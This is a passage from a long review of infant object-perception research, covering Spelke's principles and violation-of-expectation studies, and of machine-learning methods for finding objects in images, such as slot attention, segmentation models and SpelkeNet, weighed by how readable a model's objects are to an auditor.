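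The evidence for this came from other methods as well as looking times after habituation to a single display. Some experiments recorded which parts of a display infants reached for as a whole. Others habituated infants to displays of one object or two, then tested whether they treated an ambiguous display as one object or two. In a third kind, observers who didn't know what the infant was watching judged whether the infant seemed surprised when the objects moved.

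In a study by Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke, four-month-olds allowed for their own movement and responded to how a rod moved through the room, rather than to how its image moved across the eye. The infants sat in a chair that swung back and forth while they looked at the rod behind a block. For some, the rod stayed still, so its image slid across the eye. For others, it moved with the chair, so its image hardly shifted. Only the second group later treated the broken rod as new. The SAVi video model learned to predict optical flow, which measures the image movement that these infants discounted.

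Infants group objects the same way by touch. Streri and Spelke gave four-month-olds a ring to hold in each hand under a cloth. In one version the rings moved only as a rigid pair, and in another each moved freely. The infants never touched the space between them. Those who had held the rigid pair later looked longer at two separate rings, and those who had held the loose rings looked longer at a connected pair. Making the rings differ in weight, texture and shape didn't change how infants grouped them. Spelke suggests that a single process uses both sight and touch, but notes that two separate processes could happen to follow the same rules.

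The last of these experiments concerns individuation, which means judging how many distinct objects there are and whether an object is one seen before. Four-month-olds watched an object disappear behind one screen and an object emerge from behind a second. Some infants also saw the object cross the space between the screens, while others saw nothing appear there. Those who saw nothing in between later looked longer at a display of one object than at a display of two, which suggests that they had inferred two objects from the break in the path. A follow-up with a baseline group confirmed this result. It did not confirm that infants infer a single object from a continuous path, because looking in that condition did not differ from baseline. Later in the first year, infants also begin to use an object's kind to judge how many objects there are.

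### Spelke's principles

Spelke explained these findings with four principles. They apply to points on surfaces and centre on paths of connected points. Two points are connected if they are next to each other in the infant's view, lie at neighbouring depths and remain neighbours when they move.

- Cohesion: two points lie on the same object only if a path of connected points links them.
- Boundedness: two points lie on different objects only if no such path links them.
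- Rigidity: infants interpret objects as moving rigidly if such an interpretation exists.
- No action at a distance: infants interpret separated objects as moving independently of each other if such an interpretation exists.

Together, cohesion and boundedness mean that two points belong to the same object exactly when a path links them. Two motionless blocks that touch count as one object because a path runs between them where they meet. If one block slides against the other, points along the border stop being neighbours, so the path breaks and the blocks count as two objects.

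The block hides the part of the rod where a connecting path would run, so these two principles can't settle whether the ends are joined. If the ends move together, the principle of no action at a distance favours a single rod, since two separate pieces would have to move together without touching. If the ends are still, none of the principles settles the question, which fits the infants' indecision. The rigidity principle explains why infants take the rings that moved freely as two rigid objects, since a single object containing both would need a flexible middle.

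Spelke admits that the principles do not divide a scene completely. They cannot separate a horse from its rider, because the two touch and move together. She proposes that people find such boundaries by recognising familiar kinds of thing. The principles still narrow the search by ruling out an object made of the rider's head and a tree behind it. They also exclude some things that adults call one object, such as an unworn bikini.

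In *Initial knowledge*, Spelke (1994) reduced the list to three principles and applied them to reasoning about objects as well as seeing them. Cohesion now means that objects move as connected, bounded units. Continuity means that they move on connected, unobstructed paths, so they neither jump between places nor pass through each other. Contact means that objects affect each other's motion if and only if they touch. Infants at this age seem not to know other regularities that adults find obvious, such as that unsupported things fall.

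Spelke argues that these principles are innate, partly because of that contrast. Infants see things fall all day, but objects constantly disappear from view as infants move their eyes, which makes it hard to learn from experience that objects exist continuously. If infants learned about objects from experience, they should learn about falling first. She also argues that infants can't learn how objects behave until they can pick them out.

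That second argument shows that infants need some way to start, but a much simpler one might be enough, such as a tendency to group whatever moves together. Some evidence also suggests that the principles are not present at birth. Slater and colleagues repeated the rod experiment with newborns in 1990, and the newborns looked longer at the whole rod, as if they had seen two pieces. Spelke's view allows for this, since an innate ability can mature after birth, but the result makes it harder to test whether the principles are innate.

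### When colour and shape begin to matter

Very young infants can detect matching colours and aligned edges, but they don't seem to use them to find objects. Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1993), in *Gestalt relations and object perception*, tested when this changes, using solid shapes built from stacked foam discs. Some shapes had one colour and a single simple form, while others changed sharply in colour and form halfway up. Adults judged the first kind to be one object and the second kind to be two.

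Infants first habituated to one of these shapes standing on a stage. A hand then grasped the top and lifted either the whole shape or only its top half. A baseline group saw only the final positions. Three-month-olds who had watched the lifting spent 54% of their looking time on the separated halves, compared with about 42% in the baseline group. The infants seem to have expected the shape to stay in one piece. They reacted to the break at least as strongly when the two halves had different colours and forms, so these differences had not led them to expect two objects.

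The results for 96 older infants, aged five and nine months, were less clear. They spent 56% of their looking time on the separated halves of the single-coloured shape and 48% on those of the two-coloured one. This difference was statistically reliable for the two ages combined, but not for either age alone. Even these older infants gave no sign of seeing the two-coloured shape as two objects. They looked about equally at both outcomes, as if undecided.

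Other experiments give slightly different ages. Spelke describes experiments with partly hidden shapes in which seven-month-olds, but not five-month-olds, treated the visible parts of a stationary, uniformly coloured shape as one object. When the parts differed in colour and their edges pointed in different directions, seven-month-olds still did not treat them as two objects, though children of two and a half did. Infants completed faces earlier. Five-month-olds completed a partly hidden photograph of a face but not a meaningless pattern with the same outline, and four-month-olds completed neither.

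Spelke would expect this piecemeal order if infants learn these cues from objects they have already picked out by movement. An infant who sees a red ball roll can discover that it is red all over, and can later use colour to pick out a ball that isn't moving. Infant experiments therefore do not give a single standard for where object boundaries belong. A model that uses colour to separate a still cup from its saucer puts a boundary where most adults see one but three-month-olds do not.

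### When things split, pour or fall as shadows

Under the principle of cohesion, an object stays connected as it moves. Real objects can break, though, and infants seem to notice even when this happens out of sight. Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Carey and colleagues in which eight-month-olds watched an object move in and out of view behind a screen. The infants looked longer when removing the screen revealed two bodies than when it revealed one.

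Breaking an object can also disrupt an infant's sense of how much there is. In *Cohesion as a Constraint on Object Persistence in Infancy* (2008), Cheries, Mitroff, Wynn and Scholl showed infants of 10 and 12 months an experimenter placing crackers in two containers. The infants usually crawled towards the container with more. When the experimenter visibly split one of the crackers in half first, they no longer chose the larger amount. Control conditions matched the quantities and the hand movements to rule these out as causes. Adults would have no trouble with this task, because they can follow the pieces of an object as well as the object itself.

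Sand is a harder case because a pile has no fixed boundary and comes apart when poured. Van de Walle and colleagues describe early experiments by Huntley-Fenner, Carey and others that compared real sand with a solid object made to look like a pile of sand. Eight-month-olds expected the solid object to hold together and not to pass through a surface. They also seemed to know that sand would not pass through a surface, but they did not seem to expect it to come apart. Huntley-Fenner, Carey and Solimando (2002) later found that eight-month-olds could keep track of whether one or two of the solid objects were behind screens, but failed with real piles of sand. Peters and Kriegeskorte's distinction between objects and "stuff" therefore has some basis in how infants count, not only in adult vocabulary.

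Shadows look like things but break all the rules. They merge when they meet, jump from one surface to another, and move with an object that they may not touch. Van de Walle and colleagues hung a ball over a box and made a shadow appear on the box directly below it. The shadow really came from a disc inside the box, so the experimenters could move it separately from the ball. The experiment compared the way a real shadow would behave with the way a mark on the box would:

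| What moved | What a real shadow does | What a mark on the box does |
|---|---|---|
| The ball | Moves with the ball | Stays still |
| The box | Stays still under the ball | Moves with the box |

Adults found the events in the middle column more natural. The 32 infants, aged five or eight months, tended to look longer at these events, as if a normal shadow had surprised them. Van de Walle and colleagues conclude that infants wrongly apply the contact principle to shadows, and so expect a shadow to move with whatever it touches.

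A simpler explanation is that the infants may just have liked watching a dark patch slide. The shadow slides across the top of the box in both natural events and in neither of the unnatural ones. In another experiment in the series, all 12 infants looked longer when the shadow moved than when nothing did, so a moving shadow does attract them. The study is good evidence that infants notice shadows, but weaker evidence about what they take shadows to be.

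### Objects out of sight

Object permanence is the expectation that an object continues to exist when it is out of sight. Jean Piaget, who introduced the idea, tested it by hiding toys and watching whether infants searched for them. Kellman and Spelke report his finding that, until about six months, infants did not reach even for a partly hidden toy. Infants begin to reach for fully hidden objects at around 8 to 10 months, but they still make errors when someone moves the object to a new hiding place while they watch. In the last of Piaget's six stages, children can find an object that someone moved while it was hidden, for example inside a container. *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy* (2025) places this ability at 18 to 24 months.

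Besides knowing that the toy is there, a searching infant has to plan a reach, remove the cover and resist going back to the old hiding place. Violation-of-expectation experiments avoid these demands. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985), Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman first habituated infants to a screen that swung through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until it lay flat on the table. They then placed a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen hid the box as it rose, then stopped against it after about 120 degrees. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had vanished.

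The infants looked longer at the impossible event. They had already seen the full swing many times, so an infant who responded only to new movements should have looked longer at the shorter swing. Baillargeon and DeVos (1991) reported similar results at three and a half months with different events. In one, a carrot slid behind a screen with a window cut in its upper half. A short carrot could pass below the window, but a tall one should have shown through it. The infants looked longer when the tall carrot failed to appear. Together, the two studies seem to show that infants know about hidden objects about half a year before they search for them.

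### What longer looking shows

Critics of the drawbridge study think that infants may simply enjoy watching a screen swing a long way. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm* (Pätzold and Liszkowski, 2020) describes a 2012 study in which Sirois and Jackson tested this with 10-month-old infants, habituating some to the full swing and others to the shorter one. The original effect appeared again, but the infants also looked longer at full swings in general and whenever there was a box, whether or not the event was possible. Together, these two preferences could produce the original result without any belief about the hidden box.

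Sirois and Jackson also measured the infants' pupils, which widen with mental effort and surprise as well as in dim light. They found no sign of surprise at the impossible event, but without an older group that succeeded, it was hard to know whether the measure worked. Pätzold and Liszkowski added such a group. In their videos, a toy moved into an open doorway and either stopped there or carried on out of sight. A door then closed for two seconds and reopened. The important comparison used the same picture, an empty doorway, which was expected if the toy had left and unexpected if it had stopped. Because the picture was the same, differences in brightness could not explain the result.

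The pupils of 19 infants aged 18 months were wider when the toy had unexpectedly vanished. Those of 28 infants aged 10 months changed by almost the same amount on average whether the empty doorway was unexpected (−0.0390) or expected (−0.0385). Pätzold and Liszkowski suggest that younger infants do not automatically keep hidden objects in mind, and may do so only when an object matters to them, for instance because they are about to reach for it. This would fit findings that six-month-olds reach for objects in the dark.

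The contrast between the ages is weaker than these results suggest. A direct test of the difference between the two groups gave a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* (2025) also reports that infants' pupil responses reflected errors about where an object was at 9 months and correct memory of its location by 18 months. But an infant can be wrong about where an object has gone and still expect it to exist.

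*No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* (Michel, Langeloh and colleagues, 2025) raises doubts about the measure itself. Infants of 9 to 10 months saw short sequences of still pictures that ended in an expected or an unexpected way. Each sequence concerned cohesion, solidity, number or people's actions. The infants' pupils did not respond differently to the unexpected endings in any of these four areas, though only 21 of the 65 infants gave enough usable data, fewer than the planned 30. However, an earlier analysis of brain activity from a partly overlapping group of infants had found a response to unexpected endings in all four areas. If brain activity differs between events when pupil responses do not, the lack of a pupil effect is weak evidence about what infants know.

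The broadest evidence on looking times comes from *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024), which combined 76 studies with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. On average, infants looked about two seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. Some studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished. Two corrections for this reduced the estimate to 0.17 and 0.23, both still clearly above zero. A study with 16 infants could miss or exaggerate an effect this small.

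Kunin and colleagues also tested whether surprise is just a reaction to new sights. In the same experiments, infants looked longer at an expected but visually new event than at the last habituation display, by 0.24 standard deviations. If both effects had the same cause, the same factors should influence both, but they didn't. Infants who had habituated fully reacted more to new sights but not to unexpected events, while older infants reacted less to unexpected events but not to new sights. This is good evidence that the two reactions are at least partly separate, but it doesn't establish what infants know about objects in particular. The studies also covered expectations about people's actions, and they didn't include the rod or drawbridge experiments.

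The evidence from individual studies is mixed. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, found that six-month-olds looked longer both when someone had secretly swapped an object and when the object was merely new, so looking time did not distinguish surprise from novelty. The infants' looking at other people increased more after the secret swap, so that measure did distinguish the two. Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, scanned 49 adults watching events of the kind used with infants. Areas involved in attention and one area involved in physical prediction responded differently to the unexpected events, but early visual areas did not. This makes a purely visual explanation less likely for adults, though infants' brains may work differently.

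Some of the strongest support for the method comes from evidence, cited by Stahl and Kibbe (2022), that infants explore and learn in a targeted way after an event that should surprise them. Liu and colleagues describe how infants tend to bang a ball after seeing it seem to pass through a wall, and tend to drop it after seeing it float. They stop exploring if they discover that the wall had an archway in it. A preference for certain sights would not easily explain why infants choose the action that tests the property in question. Baillargeon, who ran the drawbridge study, defends the method at length with Margoni and Surian in *The violation of expectation paradigm* (2024), and they state that their review is not neutral between theories.

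The age at which object permanence begins is therefore uncertain. The findings about boundaries are more secure, because the rod, ring and chair experiments do not depend on infants being surprised by something impossible. A whole rod and a broken rod are both ordinary objects, and the infants only had to find one newer than the other. Someone who thinks infants look longer only at what seems new to them can still accept that four-month-olds see a moving, partly hidden rod as one object.

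## Four answers to the question and the reasoning behind each

Machine-learning researchers often cite studies of infants, but they draw different conclusions about how a model should represent objects. Some build separate units for objects, called slots, into the network. Others think that slots pick out the wrong things, or that existing image models already separate objects well enough. An older philosophical argument casts doubt on all of these approaches because it implies that nobody can pick out an object without knowing what kind of thing it is.

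### Building objects in

Greff and colleagues want object units because they expect them to help networks generalise, not because they want to audit anything. People can describe an object they have never seen before by its shape, colour and material, and can compare it with the objects around it. Greff and colleagues trace networks' difficulty with such tasks to the binding problem, which is that networks cannot flexibly combine pieces of information held in different places. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

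1. Making sense of new scenes requires units that a system can recombine, much as people recombine words.
2. A network that uses the same features for all objects at once loses track of which properties belong together, as with the red apple and the green pear.
3. A network that learns different features for each object avoids this, but then has no common format in which to compare objects.
4. Separate units with a common format solve both problems.
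5. Larger networks and more data are unlikely to produce such units on their own.

They conclude that designers should build in a way of forming these units and let training do the rest.

The type of slot matters too. If each slot belongs to a place in the image, an object changes slots when it moves. If each slot belongs to a category, the model can't represent two cups at once. Slot attention avoids both limits because any slot can hold any object. Locatello and colleagues compare its slots to "object files", psychologists' term for temporary records that track particular objects.

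Greff and colleagues define an object by its usefulness as a building block. In their example of balloons in front of a forest, a viewer can guess the hidden part of a balloon from the visible part, but can't tell from the forest that a completely hidden balloon is there. A viewer can therefore predict one part of a good unit well from its other parts, but can predict little about its surroundings. They expect such units to reflect independent causes in the world, and so to match people's intuitive idea of an object.

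An auditor depends on that last step, because units that help a network generalise are readable only if people recognise them. But Greff and colleagues stress that no single way of dividing a scene suits every purpose. Someone moving a stack of chairs should treat it as one object, someone counting the chairs needs to separate them, and someone repairing a chair may need to consider its parts. Greff and colleagues want networks to switch between these divisions to suit the task. An auditor would then have several lists to check, and would need to know which one the model was using.

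*Neural Concept Binder* applies the case for built-in objects to oversight. It treats a concept as a label for a group of things that share a feature, and requires that people be able to inspect and revise the concepts a model learns. It rates ordinary slot attention as only partly inspectable and not revisable, so it adds two steps. The first divides each slot into blocks, each meant to hold one property, such as colour. The second clusters the contents of each block and gives each cluster a symbol, such as A3, and some stored examples. For a new object, each block gets the symbol of the closest stored example.

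A person can then ask for examples of A3, compare them with examples of A5, or swap one for the other and see how the model redraws the object. If two symbols both mean purple, the person can merge them. They can also delete a misplaced example or add a missing one. This is probably the strongest version of the claim that built-in objects give people a readable list of concepts. It allows for errors in the initial list, since *Neural Concept Binder* acknowledges that concepts learned without labels may not match what people know about a subject.

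*Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) describes ordinary slots as "discrete, meaningful, and manipulable representations", but they are discrete only in that they are separate from one another. The numbers inside each slot vary continuously, and nothing marks where one concept ends and the next begins.

### Defining objects by what moves together

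In *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025) agree that objects are the right units but think slots are the wrong way to find them. They define an object as a group of physical things that reliably move together when a force acts on them. A robot that picks something up needs to know what will move with it, and appearance doesn't reliably show this. A logo may stand out from the bottle it is printed on, but nobody can move it separately. Human-drawn masks can mislead too, because annotators usually outline categories, which may combine several things that move separately or split one thing into parts.

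This is close to the "grab some and pull" test. Peters and Kriegeskorte point out that the test concerns what would happen if someone pulled, so a cup is an object even if nobody ever pulls it. A model given a photograph has to predict the result of a pull it can't make.

Venkatesh and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure. They train a network on internet videos to predict how the rest of a scene will move when one point moves. They then give the network a photograph and a series of "virtual pokes", each of which specifies a movement at a chosen point. If fᵣ is the direction and size of poke r, and Eᵣ(u) is the average movement that the network predicts at pixel u, the pixel's score over R pokes is

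s(u) = (1/R) Σᵣ fᵣ · Eᵣ(u)

Suppose the network receives two pokes on the side of a mug, one unit to the right and one unit up. If it predicts that the handle will move 0.9 units in the same direction as each poke, the handle scores 0.9. If it predicts that the table will stay still, the table scores 0. An automatic threshold then separates the mug's pixels from the rest. The network can also predict several outcomes for the same poke, which matters because pulling a person's hand might move only the hand or the whole person.

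This procedure doesn't require choosing the number of objects in advance. Venkatesh and colleagues argue that a fixed set of competing slots doesn't work for complex real scenes. A model with too many slots can rebuild the image without finding much structure in it, and a model with too few can't represent everything in the image.

Their definition of an object is more convincing than this claim about slots. Locatello and colleagues found that a rough upper limit on the number of objects was enough for simple block scenes, although extra slots made the masks slightly worse. The number of slots can also change after training. Later slot models partly work on photographs, though their masks are still loose. Some researchers are trying to remove the limit, and Tiwari and colleagues cite one such attempt, MetaSlot, whose title includes the phrase "break through the fixed number of slots".

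The definition also has limits. Venkatesh and colleagues describe a table-clearing robot that should treat a plate and the food on it as one unit, but a napkin lying on the plate as separate. The result can depend on where the robot pushes, because pushing the plate would carry the napkin along, while pushing the napkin might leave the plate behind. To find every object, Venkatesh and colleagues combine the predicted effects of pokes at many points.

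The definition also leaves out things an overseer may care about. When Venkatesh and colleagues built a set of test images, they excluded objects that people can't normally move, including kitchen sinks and traffic signs. This makes sense for a robot that has to pick things up, but anyone auditing a self-driving car would want traffic signs on the list.

### Using models that already separate objects

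Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, argue that slots are no longer necessary. In their view, the field's goal is to represent each object without influence from the background or other objects. A segmentation model, a network trained to outline the things in an image, makes this easy. It outlines an object, a simple program replaces everything else with grey and crops the picture, and a pretrained image network turns the result into a vector. Repeating these steps gives each object its own vector, however many objects there are. They conclude that the goal "has been largely achieved", and that the harder problem is choosing which object matters for a given decision.

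Researchers often justify object-centric models by saying that these models will learn from fewer examples or discover causes, but Rubinstein and colleagues found little evidence of either benefit. They also see no good reason to insist on training without labels. Even researchers who want to imitate infants needn't restrict a model to unlabelled still images, because infants also see motion and depth.

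If a classifier receives only a cropped dog on a grey background, an auditor knows that the grass behind the dog could have affected its answer only by influencing which outline the system chose or where it drew the edge. Slots don't give an auditor this assurance, because the network that describes each patch has usually already mixed in information from elsewhere in the image.

However, the vector for the dog is still an unlabelled list of numbers. Rubinstein and colleagues mention more interpretable representations and human feedback as hopes for future work. They show that separate objects may now be easy to obtain, but a readable inventory requires more than separate objects.

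Venkatesh and colleagues would also object to some of the outlines. They note that Segment Anything (SAM), one of the two segmentation models that Rubinstein and colleagues use, often outlines logos, shadows and parts such as camera lenses. This is less of a problem for the other model, HQES, because part of its training data comes from a collection whose outlines Venkatesh and colleagues consider closer to their own definition, although that collection includes walls and streets.

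Greff and colleagues raise a different difficulty. Segmentation usually divides a single image, but a useful object representation has to keep its identity as the object moves or disappears from view. In 2020 they also thought that objects were too varied for networks to learn about them mainly from labelled examples. The success of segmentation models counts against that prediction, at least for everyday photographs.

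It is less relevant to their claim that objects are unlikely to emerge from scale alone, because training on outlines directly teaches a network where the boundaries belong. DINO, which other researchers trained without labels or slots, is more relevant. Joy and colleagues grouped DINO's patch vectors almost as well using a method with no learned parts as they did using slot attention. This suggests that a large network can learn much of what it needs to separate objects without being designed to do so.

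### Why a list of objects is not a list of concepts

Even if one of these methods works perfectly and a model outlines all nine objects on a kitchen table, the auditor doesn't know whether the model treats any two of them as the same kind of thing.

A stronger version of this argument is that perceiving objects depends on kinds. Spelke describes the view, which she attributes to the philosophers David Hume and David Wiggins, that people can perceive the unity, boundaries and persistence only of objects of particular kinds, not of objects in general.

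The stack of chairs shows why someone might believe this. If a person asks how many things are in the corner, the answer could be one stack, six chairs or several dozen legs, seats and backs. The question has no definite answer until the person says what to count. If somebody takes the six chairs to six different rooms, the chairs still exist but the stack does not, so someone who points at the corner and asks whether "that thing" still exists also has to say which kind of thing they mean.

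If this view is right, a slot that represents an object of no particular kind has no correct boundary. A model could draw the boundaries people expect only if it had already learned something about the kinds people use, so an audit should start with those kinds. Some computer vision systems of the 1980s similarly fitted models of familiar objects directly to an image, so that they recognised an object and found its edges in a single step.

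Spelke replies that a general process divides the scene first, and recognition then refines the result. Her main evidence is that young infants can find the boundaries of objects before they have models of most kinds of thing. She thinks the general process still matters in adults. If something that looks like a single, regular object breaks apart and its pieces move in different directions, adults see several objects, even if its colours and shapes suggest one.

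People can also follow an object when it changes kind. Peters and Kriegeskorte describe how something that passes behind a screen and comes out as a different kind of thing may still look like the same object. Greff and colleagues give the more extreme example of a fairy-tale prince who becomes a frog. Readers easily understand that the frog is the prince.

A defender of Wiggins's view could answer that "connected body that moves as a whole" is a very general kind, so infants would still be picking out objects as members of a kind. That reply saves the view but makes it much weaker, because a system could find most objects without knowing what a cup or a chair is.

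Spelke in turn concedes that her general process can't separate a horse from its rider, so the two sides can agree that at least some boundaries depend on more specific kinds. This matters to an auditor because a mistake about categories may show up as a mistake about boundaries. If a model puts a horse and its rider in one slot, it may lack a separate concept of a rider, and better masks in training might not fix that.

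### Where the answers disagree

These positions are partly compatible. *Neural Concept Binder*, for example, uses built-in slots but adds a separate step to find concepts. For each main point of disagreement, the table lists a possible result and the answers it would support or weaken.

| Point of disagreement | Possible result | Would help | Would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where boundaries fall | Slots group what looks alike, even when it moves separately | Objects defined by motion | Built-in slots |
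| What happens to hidden objects | Slots keep track of objects that are out of sight | Built-in slots | Existing segmentation models, which outline what is visible |
| Whether categories match | A slot model learns the categories people use without labels | Built-in slots | The view that objects are not yet concepts |
| Whether retraining gives the same list | Each new model finds the same objects but describes them with different properties | The view that objects are not yet concepts | Built-in slots |
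| Whether people can use the list | People correct a model just as well when they see cropped objects instead of slots | Existing segmentation models | Built-in slots |
| How much of oversight the list covers | Many serious failures involve things that are not movable objects | The view that objects are not yet concepts | All the others, especially objects defined by motion |

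## Whether slots draw boundaries where people do

Slots group parts of a scene by appearance, while young infants group them by connection and movement. The two methods often give the same result because the parts of an object such as a cup tend to look alike, touch each other and move together. But they can give different results even for an everyday scene such as a laid table.

### Blocks, cups and a plate of food

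Slots easily separate a red block from a blue block when the two are touching and still. In the worked example of slot attention, two slots divided reddish patches from bluish ones in only three rounds, and the calculation has no term for whether patches touch. Three-month-olds treat such blocks as one thing until one moves relative to the other. Adults see two blocks, so slots match adults here rather than infants.

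Suppose two identical white cups stand a hand's width apart. The gap is enough for infants and adults to see two cups. But a single slot may represent both, as with the identical red blocks earlier, unless information about position distinguishes them.

A plate with food on it is harder because adults don't have a single answer. A waiter carries the plate and food as a unit, but a diner treats them as separate. By Spelke's principles, infants should see the plate and food as one object as long as nothing moves. Taken strictly, the principles would also join the plate to the table until someone lifts it. A slot model would probably separate the food from the white plate whether or not they move together, and it might put the peas from two plates in one slot.

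| Scene | Slots | Three-month-olds | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue blocks, touching and still | Two objects | One | Two |
| Two identical cups, apart | One or two | Two | Two |
| Food on a plate, still | Probably separate | One, if Spelke's principles hold | Depends on the purpose |

The cups are the most worrying case for an auditor. If a model merges them, it gives one entry for two things, and the auditor can't correct the description of one cup without changing the other. A model that separates the blocks by colour still gives the entries an adult would expect, even if it separates them for a different reason than a person would.

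### How adults divide photographs

Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, tested how adults divide scenes into objects, using 255 photographs from COCO. Each of 72 students stared at a dot in the centre of a photograph while a second dot flickered elsewhere, then pressed a button to say whether both dots were on the same object. Their answers matched COCO's human-drawn outlines 90% of the time. The team had removed photographs in which the intended object was unclear, so agreement on everyday photographs is probably lower.

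The students took longer when the dots fell on parts with different textures, when a dot was close to an edge, and when the photograph contained several objects of the same kind. Differences in texture and repeated objects also cause trouble for slots, but the students usually still answered correctly.

Adeli and colleagues then tested whether pretrained image networks contain the information needed for this task. They gave a small second network the pretrained network's feature vectors at the two dots, and trained it on about 30,000 other pairs to answer "same" or "different". Guessing would be right 50% of the time. DINOv3, the newest version of DINO, reached 91.9%, compared with 89.0% for DINOv2 and 76.5% for the original DINO. Networks trained to classify images scored between 60.0% and 72.2%.

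These results are only indirectly encouraging for slot models, because Adeli and colleagues didn't test any. The small network learned from human-drawn outlines which differences between vectors to ignore, whereas slot models learn to group without labels. DINOSAUR and SPOT usually build on the original DINO, so some of their errors may come from its weaker features rather than from the slots.

Adeli and colleagues also measured how well similarity between patches picks out an object, with no trained network on top. Across nine models, those that did better also predicted the students' reaction times better, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Grouping by similarity can therefore come quite close to adult perception if the features are good enough. DINOv3's vectors are similar across an object partly because of how the network learned, not because the object's surface looks uniform.

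### Outlines of what would move

COCO's outlines follow categories, which Venkatesh and colleagues consider the wrong standard, so they built SpelkeBench, a test based on which things would move together. They started with EntitySeg, a collection of photographs with detailed human-drawn outlines. They removed the outlines of "stuff" such as sky and ground, then removed by hand those of things that people can't normally move. They chose 500 varied photographs in which every remaining outline fitted their definition, and drew outlines themselves for 50 images from a robotics collection.

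Their model, SpelkeNet, finds objects with the virtual pokes described earlier. It works much like a language model, but its vocabulary consists of codes for small patches of colour and movement. Given a photograph and a poke, it assigns a probability to each possible movement at each point. The expected movement at point u is

E(u) = Σⱼ P(j) vⱼ

where vⱼ is a possible movement and P(j) is its probability at that point. If a mug's handle has a 70% chance of moving one unit to the right and a 30% chance of staying still, its expected movement is 0.7 units to the right. The model also receives a code that means the camera is still, since otherwise it could interpret the poke as a movement of the whole view.

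In the tests, Venkatesh and colleagues poked each object in eight directions and generated three possible outcomes per poke. They put the expected movements into the scoring formula given earlier to get each mask.

*Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to SpelkeNet called PSI, which can also predict how the scene will look after the movement. PSI scores the same as SpelkeNet on SpelkeBench, but the new comparison covers more rival methods, including a slot model. The table combines results from both papers. Each method received a point on an object and had to return that object's mask. Overlap means the same as in mBO. Recall is the share of objects whose overlap exceeds a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99.

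| Method | What it relies on | Mean overlap | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpelkeNet and PSI | Predicted motion, learned from internet videos | 0.681 | 0.541 |
| SAM2 | Human-drawn outlines | 0.623 | 0.482 |
| DINOv2-L | Similarity between patches | 0.493 | 0.252 |
| CWM | Predicted video frames after a patch moves | 0.481 | 0.327 |
| EISEN | Motion in narrower sets of videos | 0.334 | 0.158 |
| Adaptive Slot Attention | Slots | 0.253 | 0.115 |

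PSI leads SAM2, the newer version of Segment Anything, by a modest but reliable margin, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.038 to 0.077 for the difference in overlap.

The methods make different mistakes. DINO tends to merge objects of the same kind, such as the two cups. The largest version of DINOv2 scored 0.455, lower than the version in the table, so size alone doesn't fix this. SAM2 tends to split objects by texture, for example by outlining a printed design or a patch of bare skin. CWM merges neighbouring objects because it averages over several possible futures, which makes its predicted picture blurry.

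Part of SAM2's lower score comes from an ambiguity in the task. A point on a bottle's label could refer to the label or to the bottle, and SAM2 produces several outlines, each with a confidence rating. Venkatesh and colleagues used the most confident one. Choosing one at random lowered the mean overlap to 0.590, and choosing the least confident lowered it to 0.501. They did not test always choosing the largest outline, which might have selected the whole bottle more often.

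The methods also had to find objects without being given a point. SAM2 found more of them, with a recall of 0.62 against SpelkeNet's 0.46, but only 11% of its outlines matched an object in the benchmark, compared with 35% of SpelkeNet's. F1, which combines recall with this share, was 0.17 for SAM2 and 0.38 for SpelkeNet. An auditor using SAM2's list would miss fewer objects but would have to sort through about eight unmatched entries for every matched one. However, some of the unmatched entries may be accurate outlines of walls or sinks, which count as errors only because SpelkeBench leaves such things out.

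SpelkeNet's lead is less clear against ProMerge, which groups DINO's features without human-drawn outlines. ProMerge had an F1 of 0.36, which was not significantly different from SpelkeNet's (p = 0.082). ProMerge proposed fewer objects, but a larger share of its proposals were right.

A further test, which relies less on people's opinions about outlines, uses 100 photographs of objects, each paired with a second photograph taken after the object had moved. An editing program was given the first photograph, a mask of the object and the intended movement, and tried to produce the second. The edited object's overlap with the real one averaged 0.776 with SpelkeNet's masks and 0.633 with masks from Segment Anything. Three other editing programs also did better with SpelkeNet's masks. These results are good evidence that SpelkeNet's masks capture what moves together.

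### What the slot model's score means

The 2025 comparison included no slot model, so the 2026 score for Adaptive Slot Attention is the only direct evidence in either paper of how slots perform on SpelkeBench. *Adaptive Slot Attention* (2024) describes a model that chooses the number of slots for each picture, which removes one common objection to slots. The model still did far worse than every other method in the table.

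But the slot model's overlap is also only about half that of DINOv2-L, which groups patches by similarity too, so grouping by similarity can't explain the whole shortfall. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that the slot model does not generalise beyond the simple datasets it was trained on. Their notes describe how a point was turned into a mask for SAM2, DINOv2 and several other methods, but not for the slot model, and the choice could matter a great deal for a model that divides the whole picture at once. They did not test DINOSAUR, SPOT or any of the newer slot models. One slot model's poor score on unfamiliar photographs leaves open how well slots could do with better features and more varied training.

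SpelkeBench is also an imperfect measure of how infants pick out objects, because adults drew the outlines and decided which things were movable. Venkatesh and colleagues want a napkin lying on a plate to count as a separate object, but a three-month-old looking at a still picture of them would probably see one connected thing. To separate them in a photograph, a viewer has to know how napkins behave, whereas the infants in Spelke's experiments could watch one object move against another.

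Physical support also affects the predicted segment. When someone pokes the bottom item in a stack, the segment includes everything resting on it. The predicted outline can therefore depend on where the poke lands, but the benchmark has one fixed set of outlines. So a high score on SpelkeBench means a model can predict which things adults expect to move together. That is useful to an adult auditor, but it doesn't show that the model finds objects the way infants do. A closer test would be to show a model two touching blocks, slide one, and check whether the masks change. Neither paper does this.

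### Textured objects

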